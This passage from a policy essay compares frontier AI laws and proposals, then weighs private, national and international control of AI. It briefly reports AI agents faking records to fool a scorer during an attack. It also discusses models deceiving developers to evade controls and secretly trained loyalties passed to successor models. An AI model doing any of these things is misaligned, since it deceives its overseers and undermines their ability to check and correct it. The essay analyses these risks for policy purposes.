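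| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | The same |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | The same, with outside checks |
| White House Accord | Nothing directly | None | Accelerating, with self-policing |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models, demand documents, test models itself, and make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which the EU's AI Act presumes to pose a "systemic risk". But a company doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model, and the act largely doesn't apply to models that a company uses only for its own research.

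The three American states use nearly the same definitions, thresholds and structure, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. Every three months, they must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries are useful if AI is starting to automate research.

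SB 53 makes a company's safety promises binding, so it is stronger than a voluntary pledge. But the company writes the promises and can weaken them as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalty is also small. ZwillGen gives the maximum as $1 million per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every 18 hours.

California's law might not have required a report on the Hugging Face attack. Three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or harm from an actual catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did fake records to fool a scorer, but a lawyer could argue that a scorer isn't a safety control. None of the three state laws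 would have let an official stop the experiment beforehand.

New York's 2025 bill, as the legislature originally passed it, would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act dropped that ban and follows California's approach.

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sensibly requires that the auditor see unredacted documents, have no financial interest in the company and be paid the same whatever it finds. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. These audits are the closest any state has come to embedded evaluators, but the auditor checks whether a company has followed the law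 and its own framework, not whether its model is safe. The audits don't start until January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, 2026), which could be too late if the shorter timelines are right.

### The White House Accord

Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes the Accord's four layers of control. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment, and make sure the models don't hack other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. These would be good rules if somebody could enforce them. The Accord covers training, which the state laws barely cover, and its clause on hacking fits the Hugging Face attack much better than California's definitions do.

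Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement names no common auditor or standard testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and largely decide what counts as passing. CNA reports that at the December meeting on carrying out the Accord, the companies said they would aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

Breaking a promise could still have legal consequences. Arnold & Porter think regulators or private parties might sue a signatory for deceptive practices, and the Securities and Exchange Commission might act if a public company materially misled its investors. Anthropic has faced the risk of SEC action since its shares began trading in November. Governments could also make the commitments binding on their suppliers, without a new law, by writing them into contracts.

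*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a fair description, since the Accord sets no limit on speed. Trump signed a similarly mild executive order in June. It asks developers for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A month might be enough for officials to find a dangerous hacking ability, but the Accord gives them no power to stop the release.

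### *Policy on the AI Exponential*

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposes that missing power. Until then Anthropic had mainly supported transparency laws, including all three state laws. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form AI's dangers would take, so detailed rules could easily have missed the worst ones, while transparency would let legislators collect evidence first. He thinks Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, which turned out to be a serious threat to computer security, showed that the dangers had arrived.

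His proposal is based on the Federal Aviation Administration, which doesn't let an airline fly a new type of aircraft until it has passed safety tests. Developers above a compute threshold would have to let a qualified outsider test their models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block the release or reverse it. Companies would also have to protect their model weights and report incidents promptly.

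Amodei limits the blocking power to those four dangers and wants protection against political favouritism. A president who could block any model might use the power against a company that had criticised him. A narrow list of dangers helps, but a dishonest official could still exaggerate one of them, so companies would also need a quick appeal to a court.

The June proposal focuses on deployment, so it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack a month later, which came mainly from an unreleased research model. Amodei's five principles from November would also cover unreleased models. He had allowed for this change in June, writing that AI might soon look less like an aircraft and more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon.

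He wants lighter regulation for some things AI helps invent. New drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through regulators, and he fears AI will produce more good candidates than they can handle. He suggests that regulators decide now what evidence they would need to accept AI simulations in place of some tests. He also wants the government to prepare for job losses, with wage insurance at first and long-term income support if the losses last.

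### Preemption

Federal preemption can set a ceiling, which stops states from going beyond the national rules, or a floor, which overrides only weaker state laws. Accelerators want a ceiling, preferably with few national rules.

The industry's main argument for preemption is the cost of complying with many different state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the trade group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, based on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. The complaint is reasonable for AI in general but weaker for frontier safety, because three states have almost the same rules. The California and Illinois laws would also let a developer meet some duties by following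 an equivalent federal standard.

Congress has so far refused to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill, and a later attempt at preemption through the annual defence act also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In December 2025 Trump signed an order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband funds.

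Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. He is probably right, since the Constitution gives federal laws and treaties, but not a president's policies, precedence over state law. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws instead, according to Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

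The most serious proposals trade preemption for federal safety rules. In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the largest developers would have faced audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. For someone who wants to slow AI down, that might be a better deal than three state laws with small fines, although the audit rules would also have expired after three years.

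Their later, narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say that her new version would also require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte hasn't signed on. A federal minimum may lead to arguments about which law is stronger. If a state required incident reports within a day but no audits, and federal law required audits but allowed two weeks for reports, a court might have to decide which law protected people more.

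Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which makes a ceiling unlikely. A floor isn't certain either, because bills usually need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and Trump could veto one that did.

### Liability

Accelerators need liability law more than anyone else, because they oppose most rules that apply before an accident. A preemption law that also took away people's right to sue would remove the safeguard Sacks relies on. The FRONTIER Act would leave generally applicable law in place, which probably includes ordinary negligence claims.

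The Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that lawsuits are not enough. The law limits the losses of a chemical company's shareholders to what they invested because insurance, bonds and compensation funds can pay the company's victims, but nothing can compensate people for a catastrophe that kills most of them. The essay therefore calls for licences, independent tests and the authority to halt a project, as well as liability. It also cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80% of which it can't cancel. Commitments of that size would make any halt very expensive for the company, whoever ordered it.

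The Accord might make it harder to win lawsuits against companies that follow it. Arnold & Porter note that voluntary standards can come to define reasonable care. If courts accepted the Accord as the industry's standard, a company could defend itself by showing that it had followed the Accord's fairly loose terms, while one that had ignored them would be easier to sue.

Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, suspects AI companies of wanting the state to take over their legal liabilities, such as those for copyright infringement. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) reports his claim that customers will sue the AI companies unless the government nationalises them. But neither Amodei nor Altman has proposed nationalisation, and Amodei wants to keep existing liability law. Karp favours a close partnership between the state and software companies,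 which would benefit Palantir.

### Whoever controls the frontier could misuse it

Aligned AI could still be dangerous if it obeyed the wrong person. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that advanced AI would remove one of the main obstacles to seizing power. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse orders. If AI could do their jobs, a handful of people might be able to seize power without them.

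Davidson and his coauthors describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could fill the armed forces with AI that obeys him rather than the law. A company's chief executive, or a few engineers, could secretly train a model to serve them. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the hidden loyalty on to them, and people might not notice until the army depended on them. A small group could also keep the best AI for itself and use it to plan a coup, hack military systems or design weapons.

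They recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, and that independent experts check it for secret loyalties. They also recommend that several institutions have access to the strongest AI, so that nobody can use it unopposed, and that armed forces avoid depending on a single supplier.

Amodei makes similar proposals in his June essay. He would subject autonomous weapons to oversight by courts and legislatures, and ban fully autonomous weapons at home. He would give anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government the right to AI as capable as the government's. He also thinks companies need more internal checks than usual.

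Current American law mostly overlooks the danger of secretly loyal models. SB 53 covers models that help make weapons of mass destruction, commit serious crimes without human oversight or escape their developer's control. A model that secretly obeyed its developer's chief executive would not have escaped the developer's control. SB 53 also excludes lawful federal government activity from the risks it covers. The law does protect employees who report dangers, which could matter a great deal because building a secret loyalty into a model would probably take several engineers.

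The advantage of private control by several companies is that each can resist the others. Suppose that each of five companies has a 2% chance of trying to seize power. The chance that at least one tries is then nearly 10%, compared with 2% for a single project. Five companies are still safer if facing four capable rivals cuts an attempt's chance of success to less than about a fifth of what it would be with no rivals. That seems plausible when the companies have similar capabilities, but much less so if one is far ahead.

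National control would give frontier AI to a state that already has an army, police and tax revenue. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that such a dangerous technology shouldn't be in the hands of oligarchs. Voters can at least remove a president, but most have no say over a chief executive. But nationalisation would end the separation between the people who build AI and the people who command soldiers, and it would probably end competition too. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes state control and ownership, and says that every major technological revolution brings calls for them. He may be right about the pattern, but most earlier technologies couldn't replace the people a would-be dictator needs. AI could, which makes a monopoly on it more dangerous, whether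 private or state-run.

A national project could reduce the risk if Congress had its own technical staff inside the project, courts could review its orders and several teams had to approve each change to a model's training. These safeguards would have to be in place before the project got far ahead. Secrecy would weaken all of them, and a race with China is the most likely reason for secrecy.

Under international control, more people would have to agree to an abuse of power. A president would have to deceive or overpower foreign partners as well as his own officials, and those partners would have their own engineers looking for hidden loyalties in the models. But an international project with a monopoly would have no outside rival to resist it if those checks failed, and the country with the data centres might still take it over. The design is safest if no single country can run the models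 alone and member states keep some capable AI of their own. The second condition is hard to combine with the monopoly MacAskill wants in order to slow development.
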